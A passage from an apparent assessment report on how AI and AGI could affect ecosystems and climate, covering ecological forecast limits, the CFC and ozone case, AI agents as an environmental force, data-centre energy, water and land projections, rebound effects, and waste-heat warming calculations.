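Even the direction of a change may be uncertain. Adding fish to a lake might increase the algae, because the fish eat the small animals that eat algae, or reduce the algae through a longer chain of effects. Petchey and colleagues describe work by the ecologist Peter Yodzis, who counted an effect as predictable only if it went the same way in at least 95% of his simulations. Many effects failed this test because he did not know precisely how strongly each species affected the others. Later research found that ecologists can sometimes measure these strengths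 accurately enough to predict the direction of an effect, although this gets harder as the number of species rises.

Three-day weather forecasts improved from scores of about 80% in the 1980s to over 95% in 2013, and week-long forecasts improved from about 40% to 70%. Meteorologists have well-understood equations and more than a century of standardised measurements, which ecologists mostly lack. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) report that ecologists still rarely publish forecast horizons, so people who use their forecasts don't know how far ahead to trust them. Methods Blog's *Predictability or pondering prediction* (2025) points out that conservation managers increasingly rely on ecological forecasts because of climate change.

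A forecast horizon can also be a distance from familiar conditions. Petchey and colleagues give the example of a model that works only up to 5 °C of warming. This kind of horizon may matter more than a time horizon in an assessment of AGI, because AGI could push ecosystems into conditions in which no one has observed them.

### Chaos in the wild

For decades most ecologists thought chaos was rare outside the laboratory. One survey of 634 population records found it in only one. But many earlier surveys used models in which a population's size depends only on its own previous size, so the effects of predators, prey and competitors looked like random noise.

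A team of ecologists has since tested 172 records with more flexible methods. They first tried six methods on simulated populations to see which could tell chaos from noise, and kept three. The most reliable of these missed 29% of the chaotic simulations and wrongly flagged 4% of the others as chaotic. It found chaos in 34% of the real records. When the team restricted the same method to the older kind of model, the figure fell to about 10%.

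| Group | Share of records with chaos |
|---|---|
| Plant plankton | 81% |
| Animal plankton | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fish | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

These percentages are less reliable because nearly all the plankton records came from a single location. When the team counted locations instead of records, it found chaos in 12 out of 57. However, birds and mammals supplied more than half of the records but make up less than 1% of species, so the overall figure may understate how common chaos is in nature.

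Forecast errors also grow more slowly for populations of large animals. The team estimates that if two species have chaotic populations and animals of one weigh a million times as much as animals of the other, errors grow about ten times more slowly for the heavier species. Chaos is therefore a poor reason to call the future of elephants or whales unpredictable. Their future depends much more on what people, or AGI systems, decide to do with land and sea.

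### Tipping points

Some ecosystems absorb pressure for years with little visible change and then shift abruptly. A shallow lake may stay clear while fertiliser washes in from nearby farms, because water plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients. Beyond a certain level of fertiliser, called a tipping point, algae cloud the water and the plants die for lack of light. The loose mud then makes the water even cloudier. Extrapolating from the clear years would not predict this change. Reducing the fertiliser to just below the tipping point will not clear the lake, because the plants that kept the water clear are gone.

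Ecosystems may show warning signs before they reach a tipping point. Petchey and colleagues describe "critical slowing down", in which an ecosystem near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Suppose that a healthy lake still shows half the effect of a disturbance after one month, while a lake near its tipping point still shows 90%. The effects of successive disturbances accumulate more in the second lake, making its random swings about twice as wide. Ecologists can look for this pattern without understanding its cause, but Petchey and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had studied how far ahead it gives warning. A rapidly expanding economy might push a lake past its tipping point before anyone had enough measurements to see the pattern.

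### Why totals are easier

If 1,000 species each have an independent 10% chance of dying out this century, the number lost will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, although nobody could say which species would disappear. Similarly, if the biomass of each of 100 equally common species fluctuates independently by 50%, their total biomass fluctuates by only 5%. Competition can make the total steadier still, since when one grass fails, its neighbours get more light and water.

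Petchey and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation of competing species. When the species could evolve, forecasts of total biomass stayed useful for longer than forecasts of a single species. When they could not evolve, both kinds of forecast stayed useful for about the same length of time, so totals are not always easier to predict.

The cancelling also breaks down when one cause affects every species at once. If the fluctuations of the 100 species had a correlation of just 0.2 with each other, their total would fluctuate by about 23% instead of 5%, and adding more species would hardly reduce it. An economy run by AGI could be such a cause, since it might clear land or warm the climate across whole continents. An assessor trying to predict total biomass would then learn more from studying the economy's demand for land and energy than from studying each species.

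An accurate total can also hide a decline in wild animals, as it has for mammals since the 1850s.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

A technology can also have effects that nobody thinks to include in a forecast. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from 1928, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, and their makers designed them not to react with anything. This made them safer in household refrigerators than earlier chemicals, some of which were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans too.

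For decades, nobody could measure the traces of CFCs that escaped into the air. In the late 1950s, the British scientist James Lovelock designed the electron capture detector, which could register a few molecules of a gas, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. By the early 1970s, he had found CFCs in the atmosphere. The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about this and wondered what would happen to them. "As chemists we knew that they would react eventually," he recalled.

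Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina published their answer in 1974. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom could destroy 100,000 molecules of ozone in this way, and ozone protects life at the surface from ultraviolet light.

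Governments responded slowly. According to University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*, the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978 and a voluntary European limit on production followed in 1979, but growth in other uses offset the reductions. In October 1983, ozone over the Halley research station in Antarctica fell below 200 Dobson units, the usual measure of its thickness, for the first time. Joe Farman and colleagues published the Antarctic measurements in May 1985. The cause was still uncertain that November, according to the climate science site RealClimate. In 1987, 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the favourable outcome to luck rather than good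 judgement.

An assessor in 1928 who knew that CFCs hardly react with anything or dissolve in rain could have predicted that they would build up in the air, and that the amount there could never exceed the amount manufactured. But the assessor could not have known how much people would use, and had no instrument to measure the build-up. It would also have been very hard to foresee that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. Even the scientists who warned of this in 1974 did not predict a hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

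A rule that treated every long-lasting chemical as suspect would have caught CFCs, but it would also have caught harmless substances and might have kept people using earlier, more dangerous refrigerants. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such cases, describes regulation as a balance between restricting innovation too much and too little. It acknowledges that nobody could have foreseen some of the harmful consequences. In other cases, people ignored clear warnings, so better foresight would not have helped. The companion chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, therefore focuses on when the first credible scientific warning came. For CFCs, that was 1974, 46 years after their invention and 13 years before the treaty.

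In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people can't yet see its effects. By the time they can, industries and habits have grown up around it and made it hard to change. In 1930, a few companies could have dropped CFCs at little cost, but they had no reason to. By 1985 there was a reason to, but the chemicals were in refrigerators around the world. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after finding a mistake.

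AGI might be easier to correct than CFCs in one respect, since a developer can update software everywhere in a day. Its physical effects would still be hard to reverse. CFCs remain in the air for decades after their release, and a software update would not bring back an extinct species.

### Many agents at once

The ecologist Matthias Rillig of the Freie Universität Berlin thinks AI could change the environment in ways that are even harder to trace. *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change* (Rillig, 2026), published in *Environmental Science & Technology*, discusses AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. Rillig argues that until now, all causes of global environmental change could be traced to human decisions. People still design and deploy the agents, but they would be several steps removed from the effects. He regards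 this as a more fundamental change than data centres' use of resources.

Some agents would affect ecosystems directly because people had put them in charge. Rillig expects this first in places that people already manage closely, such as farms, plantations and city parks. An agent might control the weeding, watering, fertiliser and pesticides on a farm. If its owner told it to maximise profit, it might give little weight to soil health or pollinating insects.

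Indirect effects would probably be more widespread than direct ones. Rillig's newsletter post *AI agency as a new force in global environmental change* (2026) lists finance, construction, planning, healthcare and traffic as fields in which AI agents would make decisions that affect the environment. An agent might promote a chemical because consumers like its properties, and the chemical might then build up in the environment, much as CFCs did.

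Rillig also describes possible benefits. Agents that control traffic could reduce greenhouse gas emissions and perhaps particles from tyre wear. With good monitoring and training, agents that manage ecosystems could respond faster than people do now and use more evidence. He wants governments to support such uses but is less hopeful if profit and power remain the main motives.

Rillig thinks the sheer number of AI agents may be why their effects are hard to foresee, and writes that "we have simply no idea what could happen". His paper presents an argument without data or a model. The journal labels it as not peer-reviewed, although he says editors gave two rounds of comments. Large numbers alone do not make something unpredictable. A room contains far more air molecules than there will ever be AI agents, yet its air pressure is easy to predict because the molecules' motions average out. The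 effects of AI agents may not average out if the agents respond to one another, or if millions of them run on the same model and make the same mistake.

Although that quotation sounds agnostic, Rillig does expect agents to alter the intensity, location and combination of existing kinds of environmental change. He doubts that they would create new kinds. If he is right, assessors can keep measuring land use, pollution and invasive species instead of drawing up an entirely new list. His proposals include testing agents in simulations before release, checking their actions while they run and auditing their decisions afterwards. He does not know who would enforce these measures across competing companies and countries.

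### Forecasts that change the outcome

People read forecasts and act on them, which can change the outcome. This is called reflexivity. Rowland and Molina's 1974 warning about ozone helped bring about controls that prevented much of the damage, so the absence of that damage doesn't show that they were wrong. A forecast can also make things worse. If scientists predict plentiful fish, more boats may set out and the stock may collapse. Petchey and colleagues recommend that ecologists build such reactions into their models.

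A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose that loggers would clear 120 square kilometres of a forest if nobody published a forecast, and that officials protect half a square kilometre for every square kilometre of clearing that a forecast predicts. A forecast of 120 would then be wrong, because officials would protect 60 and loggers would clear only the other 60. A forecast of 80 would come true, because officials would protect 40 and loggers would clear the remaining 80. But the forecaster has to know in advance how officials will react, and people may react differently to a forecast about AGI than to one about logging. AI agents could also read forecasts, and might act on them before any official has read them.

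Conditional statements avoid much of this problem. "If CFC production continues, ozone will decline" remains true after governments stop the production.

The table sorts the main uncertainties by what could reduce them. "Only waiting" means the information does not exist yet but should appear before the final outcome does. "Irreducible" means nobody could predict the detail far in advance, however much they measured.

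| Source of uncertainty | What could reduce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny errors that grow in a chaotic population | Irreducible beyond the forecast horizon | Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only a fixed amount of time |
| Luck in individual births and deaths | Irreducible | It matters most in small populations, where there is little averaging |
| How strongly species affect one another | More data | Ecologists can measure it in experiments and field studies |
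| Where a tipping point lies | More data | Similar ecosystems and slower recovery give clues, though not always in time |
| Side effects of a substance that nobody has invented | Only waiting | Nobody can test it until it exists |
| How many AI agents there will be, and with what goals | Only waiting | It depends on decisions that people have not yet made |
| How AI agents affect one another | More data | Developers can run them together in simulations, which may miss some real conditions |
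| How people will react to a forecast | Only waiting | Past reactions are a guide, but people may respond differently next time |

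## Extrapolating from AI's present use of energy, water and land

Extrapolation means measuring how a quantity has changed and assuming the trend will continue. Most public claims about AI and the environment are extrapolations. Nearly all large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Because most of the computers running today will still be running next year, extrapolation works better for the electricity used by the world's data centres than for plankton numbers, which can crash within weeks.

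### Three layers of effect

Suppose a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes. The direct effect is that the computers use electricity, water for cooling and metals for their chips. An indirect effect comes from what the company does with the AI. In this case, the vans burn less fuel because their routes are shorter. A systemic effect comes from changes in prices, habits or institutions, such as when deliveries become cheaper and customers order more.

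*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) sorts 523 studies of AI's environmental effects into these layers.

| Layer | In the delivery example | Share of studies | Share of those with mainly positive findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Electricity for the computers | about 31% | 69% |
| Indirect | Less fuel per parcel | 58% | 92% |
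| Systemic | More parcels | 11% | 53% |

82% of the studies describe AI as good for the environment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure is a share of studies, not a measure of carbon or land. Many of the studies look at software designed to save energy. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found none that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens polluting industries such as fossil fuels.

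Research is also scarcest on the topics that matter most to wildlife. Energy use and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the research and water for less than 5%, while few studies cover land, materials or biodiversity. The review's main searches stopped at the end of 2024, so it includes little research on the boom since then.

### Electricity in 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The 2025 figure was about 1.7% of the world's electricity. In 2025, the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published in April 2026, projected 950 TWh, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's newest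 projection, from November 2026, is 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Only part of this electricity is for AI, since data centres also stream films and process payments. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and to make up about 75% of the growth in the total. It follows that these centres used roughly 35 to 40% of the total in 2025 and would use somewhat more than half in 2030. These percentages only approximate AI's own share, because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones do some other work. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 400 TWh for AI in 2030. A headline that attributes the full 950 TWh to AI therefore overstates its consumption about twofold, perhaps more.

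Analysts can build such a projection from the equipment up:

electricity = servers × full power of each × average load × cooling and other overheads × hours

If a million servers each draw 10 kilowatts at full power and average 60% of that, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth, they would use about 63 TWh a year. It is harder to predict how many servers there will be. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA uses data on worldwide shipments of AI servers and satellite images of 93 large AI sites under construction, then allows for shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids can currently supply, and the IEA does not expect them to build it all.

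The result depends heavily on the average load. The world's data centres have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, and developers should add another 120 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Running all 240 gigawatts continuously would use about 2,100 TWh a year, so the IEA's 1,000 TWh implies an average load of a little under half, much as today. At 60%, the same data centres would use about 1,260 TWh.

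Extrapolating from recent growth rates gives a similar answer. Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). It grew by 17% in 2025. Starting from 485 TWh, five more years of growth at 12% would bring it to about 850 TWh, and five years at 17% to about 1,060 TWh.

The Star's article forecasts that consumption "will more than double by 2030". However, the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) explains that the agency's yearly outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". The 2030 figure is therefore a projection that assumes particular policies and a particular rate of construction.

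### The record of earlier forecasts

In a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and thought the digital economy could be using half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the 8% estimate roughly eight times too high. In 2010 data centres used about 2% of US electricity, and even with home computers and networks included, the total was nowhere near half.

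High estimates appeared again in the 2010s. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres worldwide would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030 under their middle case and about 1,100 TWh under their best case. The IEA's current projection, made after the AI boom began, is still below their best case.

In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues explained much of the error. They estimated that computing in data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, so the energy needed for each unit of computing must have fallen by about 20% a year. Processors had become more efficient, software let one server do the work of several, and companies had moved their computers from small server rooms into large data centres that wasted less power on cooling. Forecasters who extrapolated from internet traffic without accounting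 for these savings got a figure several times too high.

But data centres' electricity use did not stay flat for long, so extrapolating from this period also gave the wrong answer. Extending the 2010 to 2018 trend gives about 215 TWh for 2025, less than half the IEA's estimate for that year, although the two teams used different methods.

Several things have changed since AI use took off in 2023. Some of the earlier savings, such as those from companies closing their own server rooms, can't be repeated. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers grew elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. People have also started using AI for tasks that need much more energy. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If people replaced every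 conventional internet search with a simple AI query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, yet energy consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

Forecasts of AI's energy use can still be too high or too low. They will overshoot if they count tasks but ignore efficiency gains, and undershoot if they rely on those gains and miss the next energy-intensive use. The IEA's total for 2025 matched its earlier projection, but one year is limited evidence that its projections are reliable.

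### Water, land and minerals

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity used for AI. According to Data Centre Review's *UN warns AI data centres cannot be judged on carbon alone* (2026), data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, with a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres and a land footprint that could exceed 14,500 square kilometres. UN India's *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* describes that area as about twice the size of greater Jakarta. The water figure includes both cooling and energy production. The land figure includes power generation and its supply chains, so data centres would not occupy most of this land.

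Dividing the totals gives about 10 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour and 15 square kilometres of land for each terawatt-hour. These ratios depend on the source of the electricity. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States in 2030, and coal to supply about half in China. In the European Union, renewables are likely to supply nearly 70% of data centres' electricity. Aczel and colleagues emphasise that the three footprints don't always shrink together. For example, replacing a coal plant with a hydroelectric dam reduces carbon emissions, but the reservoir floods land and loses water to evaporation.

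The totals are small on a global scale. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and the projected water footprint of 9.3 cubic kilometres is about 0.2% of that. The land footprint is about 0.01% of the Earth's land surface, whereas crops and livestock take up more than a third. The local effects can still be serious. Luna Carmeno and colleagues note that companies often build data centres in regions that are already short of water.

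There is no comparable total for minerals. Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that mining for lithium, cobalt and rare earths depletes water, pollutes and reduces biodiversity, and that chip factories use millions of litres of ultrapure water a day. Many of the studies they reviewed attribute 30 to 50% of AI's lifetime carbon emissions to making the hardware and buildings. UNU-INWEH estimates that the electricity used by data centres will have a carbon footprint of 399 million tonnes in 2030. If electricity accounts for the remaining 50 to 70% of emissions, the total would be about 570 to 800 million tonnes.

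The best answer to test question (a) is therefore about 950 to 1,000 TWh of electricity, 9 billion cubic metres of water and 15,000 square kilometres of land. A reasonable range for electricity is 850 to 1,250 TWh. Consumption would reach the lower end if it grew by 12% a year, and the upper end if operators used a larger share of the planned capacity than they do of today's. The starting point is also uncertain, because the United Nations University's estimate for 2025 is 448 TWh, 8% below the IEA's. The margin for water and land should be much wider, perhaps a factor of two either way, because any error in the electricity figure carries over to them and the energy sources may also change.

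AGI would probably make little difference to this projection of energy, water and land use. A company that built AGI in 2028 would still have to wait for chips, electrical transformers and power lines, so most of the projected footprint would occur even without AGI.

### Savings and the rebound effect

Software that helps a factory or a power grid run better can save more energy than the computers running it use. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that data centres may use in 2030. But the saving depends on energy companies and others overcoming obstacles such as fragmented data and a shortage of digital skills.

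Nicholas Stern and colleagues made a more ambitious estimate in 2025. They calculated that AI could cut emissions from three sectors (electricity, meat and dairy, and cars) by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They expected AI's own emissions to be 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Most of the reduction comes from people adopting cleaner products faster, such as meat substitutes and electric cars, so the estimate depends on what shoppers and governments do as well as on what AI can do.

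Both estimates belong to the indirect layer, and systemic effects could cancel the savings. When something takes less energy, it usually gets cheaper, and people do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel for each delivery by 20%, the outcome depends on how many extra deliveries follow (the numbers are invented):

| Growth in deliveries | Total fuel compared with before | Result |
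|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | The full saving |
| 10% | 88% | A rebound of 40%, since 8 of the 20 points are lost |
| 25% | 100% | No saving |
| 40% | 112% | Fuel use rises, which economists call backfire |

If the saving per unit of activity is a fraction *s*, activity has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to cancel it. Growth of 25% cancels a 20% saving, and a doubling of activity cancels a 50% saving.

Nobody knows where AI would fall in this table. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that only 31% of the studies of systemic effects, or about 18 of the 523 environmental studies, deal with rebound, and that research on systemic effects is mostly conceptual. They say rebound is already happening within AI, because computing has become more efficient while total electricity use has kept growing. Those trends are consistent with rebound but don't prove it, because people would have used AI more anyway as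 it became more capable, and only the extra use that comes from lower costs counts as rebound.

AI could also have a broader effect on energy demand through economic growth. If it makes workers more productive, people will earn and spend more, which the IEA estimates could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%, depending on how widely people use AI. Most of the extra income would go to rich countries and to office-based services, which need relatively little energy for each dollar earned. Subtracting the 3% saving gives a net effect between a 2% fall and a 1% rise, before counting the data centres, so it is unclear from the IEA's estimates whether AI would reduce or increase energy use. This subtraction is rough, because the two percentages may refer to slightly different totals. The agency adds that energy policy and technology matter much more than AI-driven growth.

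Targeted advertising is another systemic effect. Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that 40% of studies of systemic effects examine changes in what people buy, for example when software recommends products they would not otherwise have looked for. The effects of many AI agents making decisions across the economy would be even harder to extrapolate, because there is almost no past data on them.

### Whether the race to AGI is the larger danger

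Some researchers think AI's current environmental footprint deserves more attention than anything AGI might do. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless" and argue that the race to build it is the greater threat.

In an essay, Hattiangadi and colleagues respond to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI systems will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then rapidly produce superhuman AI. They object that progress requires better hardware, data and training methods, any of which could delay it, and that it might also require new discoveries in cognitive science. They argue that no one can give a precise plan for building AGI, and that AI systems' ability to write and debug programs is little reason to think they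 will work one out. They conclude that any rational estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity should be minuscule.

On climate, they argue that companies racing to build AGI need a great deal of electricity, and that most of the additional supply will come from fossil fuels because low-carbon sources are arriving late. They say the world is already set to exceed 1.5 °C of warming and could reach 2.8 °C by 2100, and that avoiding catastrophe would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of this decade. Even if AGI could solve the climate problem, they argue, it would probably come too late.

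The objections to the 2028 forecast are reasonable, but they don't support the word "minuscule". If unknown bottlenecks make the date of AGI highly uncertain, as the essay says, then it is also hard to justify confidence that AGI won't come soon. People have often built things that worked before they understood why, as they did with steam engines before thermodynamics. The argument also concerns the next few years, whereas test questions (c) and (d) run to 2100.

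Hattiangadi and colleagues have a stronger case that the race harms the climate, because the emissions occur whether or not AGI ever arrives. Coal and gas supply close to 60% of data centres' electricity, according to Tom's Hardware, and the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. But Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate the scale when they write that AI will account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030. The IEA's 3% is a share of electricity, and it covers all data centres. Their projected 950 TWh is about 0.8% of all the energy that final users consume, and AI's part is smaller. The IEA expects data centres to produce about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

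The effect is much more concentrated in some countries than these averages suggest. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*). Worldwide, they account for less than a tenth of the growth to 2035 in the IEA's scenario (International Institute of Refrigeration, *World Energy Outlook 2025*).

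The claim that the race is the *larger* danger depends on AGI being remote. Someone who thinks AGI may arrive within decades can reply that present footprints are a poor guide to a world in which AI drives economic growth. Data centres use less than 1% of the energy that people consume, and farms, factories, vehicles and homes use nearly all the rest. If AGI made the whole economy grow much faster, the effect on the other 99% could be far larger than the footprint of the computers. The economic studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed predict anything from negligible to potentially unbounded growth, mainly because their assumptions about how capable AI will become differ.

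### How far ahead extrapolation works

A small difference in the assumed growth rate leads to a large difference in projected electricity use if the trend runs for long enough. The table projects data centres' electricity use from 485 TWh in 2025 at two rates, the average growth rate over the five years to 2024 and the growth rate in 2025.

| Year | At 12% a year (TWh) | At 17% a year (TWh) | Higher figure ÷ lower |
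|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 850 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
| 2035 | 1,510 | 2,330 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 2,650 | 5,110 | 1.9 |
| 2050 | 8,250 | 24,600 | 3.0 |

A grid planner could work with either figure for 2030, but the higher figure for 2050 equals most of the electricity the world used in 2025. The data don't show which rate is right, or whether any steady rate will last until 2050.

Analysts can reasonably forecast data centres' electricity use about five years ahead, or ten at most. For the years until about 2030, they can count things that already exist, such as chip orders, building sites and applications for grid connections. Building a renewable power plant takes one to five years and new transmission lines can take several times longer, so a shortage of lines may limit growth well into the 2030s. These constraints help analysts estimate the maximum electricity use, but reveal little about how much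 companies will want. The IEA includes a higher case after 2030, once manufacturers have relieved the present shortages.

How far ahead a trend can be extrapolated also depends on how long the causes of growth stay the same. AGI could change how fast the economy grows and who decides what gets built. The old trend would then stop being a guide to future resource use, even if it had held perfectly before.

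Extrapolating further ahead can still show which effects are too small to matter much. If data centres' electricity use grew by 17% a year until 2050, and the land needed for each terawatt-hour stayed the same, data centres and their power supply would occupy about 377,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Japan or 0.25% of the world's land. An AI economy that left little room for wild ecosystems would have to do so mainly by expanding mines, farms, factories and cities, or by building far more computers than this trend implies.

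## Calculating how fast growth could heat the planet

Although AGI could break the trends that analysts extrapolate, the energy an economy uses would still turn into heat. The energy in petrol ends up as heat in a car's engine, brakes and tyres and in the surrounding air, and a data centre turns practically all its electricity into heat. Analysts can therefore assume a growth rate for energy use and calculate how much waste heat an economy would release, without knowing what the energy is for. The result is a projection, as test question (b) requires.

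In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produce would be comparable to the energy Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) quote him and work out the consequences for any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep using more energy.

### The Earth's energy balance

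A planet's temperature settles where its surface loses as much energy as it gains. For an average square metre of surface, Balbi and Lingam write:

*S*/4 × (1 − *A*) + ½*εσT*⁴ + *Q* = *σT*⁴

| Term | Meaning | Value today (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| *S*/4 × (1 − *A*) | Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 238 |
| ½*εσT*⁴ | Heat that the atmosphere sends back down | about 152 |
| *Q* | Waste heat | 0.04 |
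| *σT*⁴ | Heat that the surface radiates | 390 |

*S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre on a surface facing the Sun. Dividing by four gives the average over the whole globe, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius. *A* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

*T* is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but count from absolute zero. Earth's average is 288 K, or 15 °C. Any warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and *σ* is the constant in that law. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction *ε* of this heat and sends half of what it absorbs back down, which is the greenhouse effect.

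Balbi and Lingam calculate *Q* by dividing the world's energy use in 2022, about 180,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), by the number of hours in a year and the Earth's surface area, which gives 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, almost seventy times as much, so waste heat has hardly any effect on today's global climate.

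Solving the equation for the warming that *Q* causes gives:

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1]

One extra watt per square metre comes to about 0.3 K. Ten kelvin takes about 35 watts, some 870 times today's waste heat.

The equation treats the planet as a single point with a fixed albedo, so Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre, their formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. They expect their figures to be generally too low because the formula omits changes that warming causes. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists usually estimate that carbon dioxide, with such feedbacks included, causes about 0.75 K of warming for each watt per square metre. If that held for waste heat too, only about 13 watts per square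 metre would warm the planet by 10 K.

### How long growth could continue

If energy use grows by a fraction *r* each year, the time it takes to multiply 870-fold is:

years = ln(870) / ln(1 + *r*)

That gives 680 years at 1% growth and 48 years at 15%. Many papers use the shorter form ln(870)/*r*, which treats growth as continuous and gives 677 and 45 years.

Balbi and Lingam collect several estimates of how much warming life can tolerate. For each estimate, the table gives the waste heat that would produce that much warming and the time to reach it.

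| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat needed (W/m²) | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of global biodiversity | 20 | 627 | 315 | 45 |
| 10 K | Heat stress across many species | 35 | 680 | 342 | 48 |
| 12 K | Large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people | 42 | 700 | 352 | 50 |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water | 172 | 841 | 423 | 60 |

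The thresholds are rough. The lowest comes from simulations in which species depend on one another, so that one extinction leads to others, and the next two come from studies of heat stress. Balbi and Lingam add that temperatures changed by around 10 K in a couple of past mass extinctions. The last threshold depends on physics more than biology and varies with the planet.

At 15% annual growth, the choice of threshold makes little difference to the timing. Losing the oceans takes more than eight times as much heat as the collapse of biodiversity, but would happen only 15 years later. An error in the estimate of today's waste heat matters little for the same reason. The growth rate matters much more, and it is also the number people know least about.

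The answer to test question (b) therefore depends on the rate. The next table assumes that all the energy comes from fuels or nuclear power, and leaves out both feedbacks and greenhouse warming. If growth began when AGI arrived, the economy would release:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Waste heat after 30 years (W/m²) | Warming | Waste heat after 50 years (W/m²) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
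| 2% | 0.07 | 0.02 K | 0.11 | 0.03 K |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.05 K | 0.46 | 0.14 K |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.2 K | 4.7 | 1.4 K |
| 15% | 2.6 | 0.8 K | 43 | 12 K |
| 26% | 41 | 12 K | 4,200 | 310 K |

At 2% annual growth, close to the average since the 1960s, waste heat would remain a minor problem throughout this century. At 15%, it would match today's greenhouse heating after about thirty years and then quickly exceed it. In the bottom right corner, the planet reaches about 325 °C, hot enough to melt tin, so growth at 26% a year could not last that long on Earth. The warming figures are for the temperatures at which the planet would eventually settle. Because oceans warm slowly, ten kelvins of warming would arrive about six years later at 15% growth.

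### From smarter software to more factories

World energy use has never sustained growth of 15% a year for decades. Arguments that AGI could cause such growth usually combine an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, with an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories rapidly build more robots and factories.

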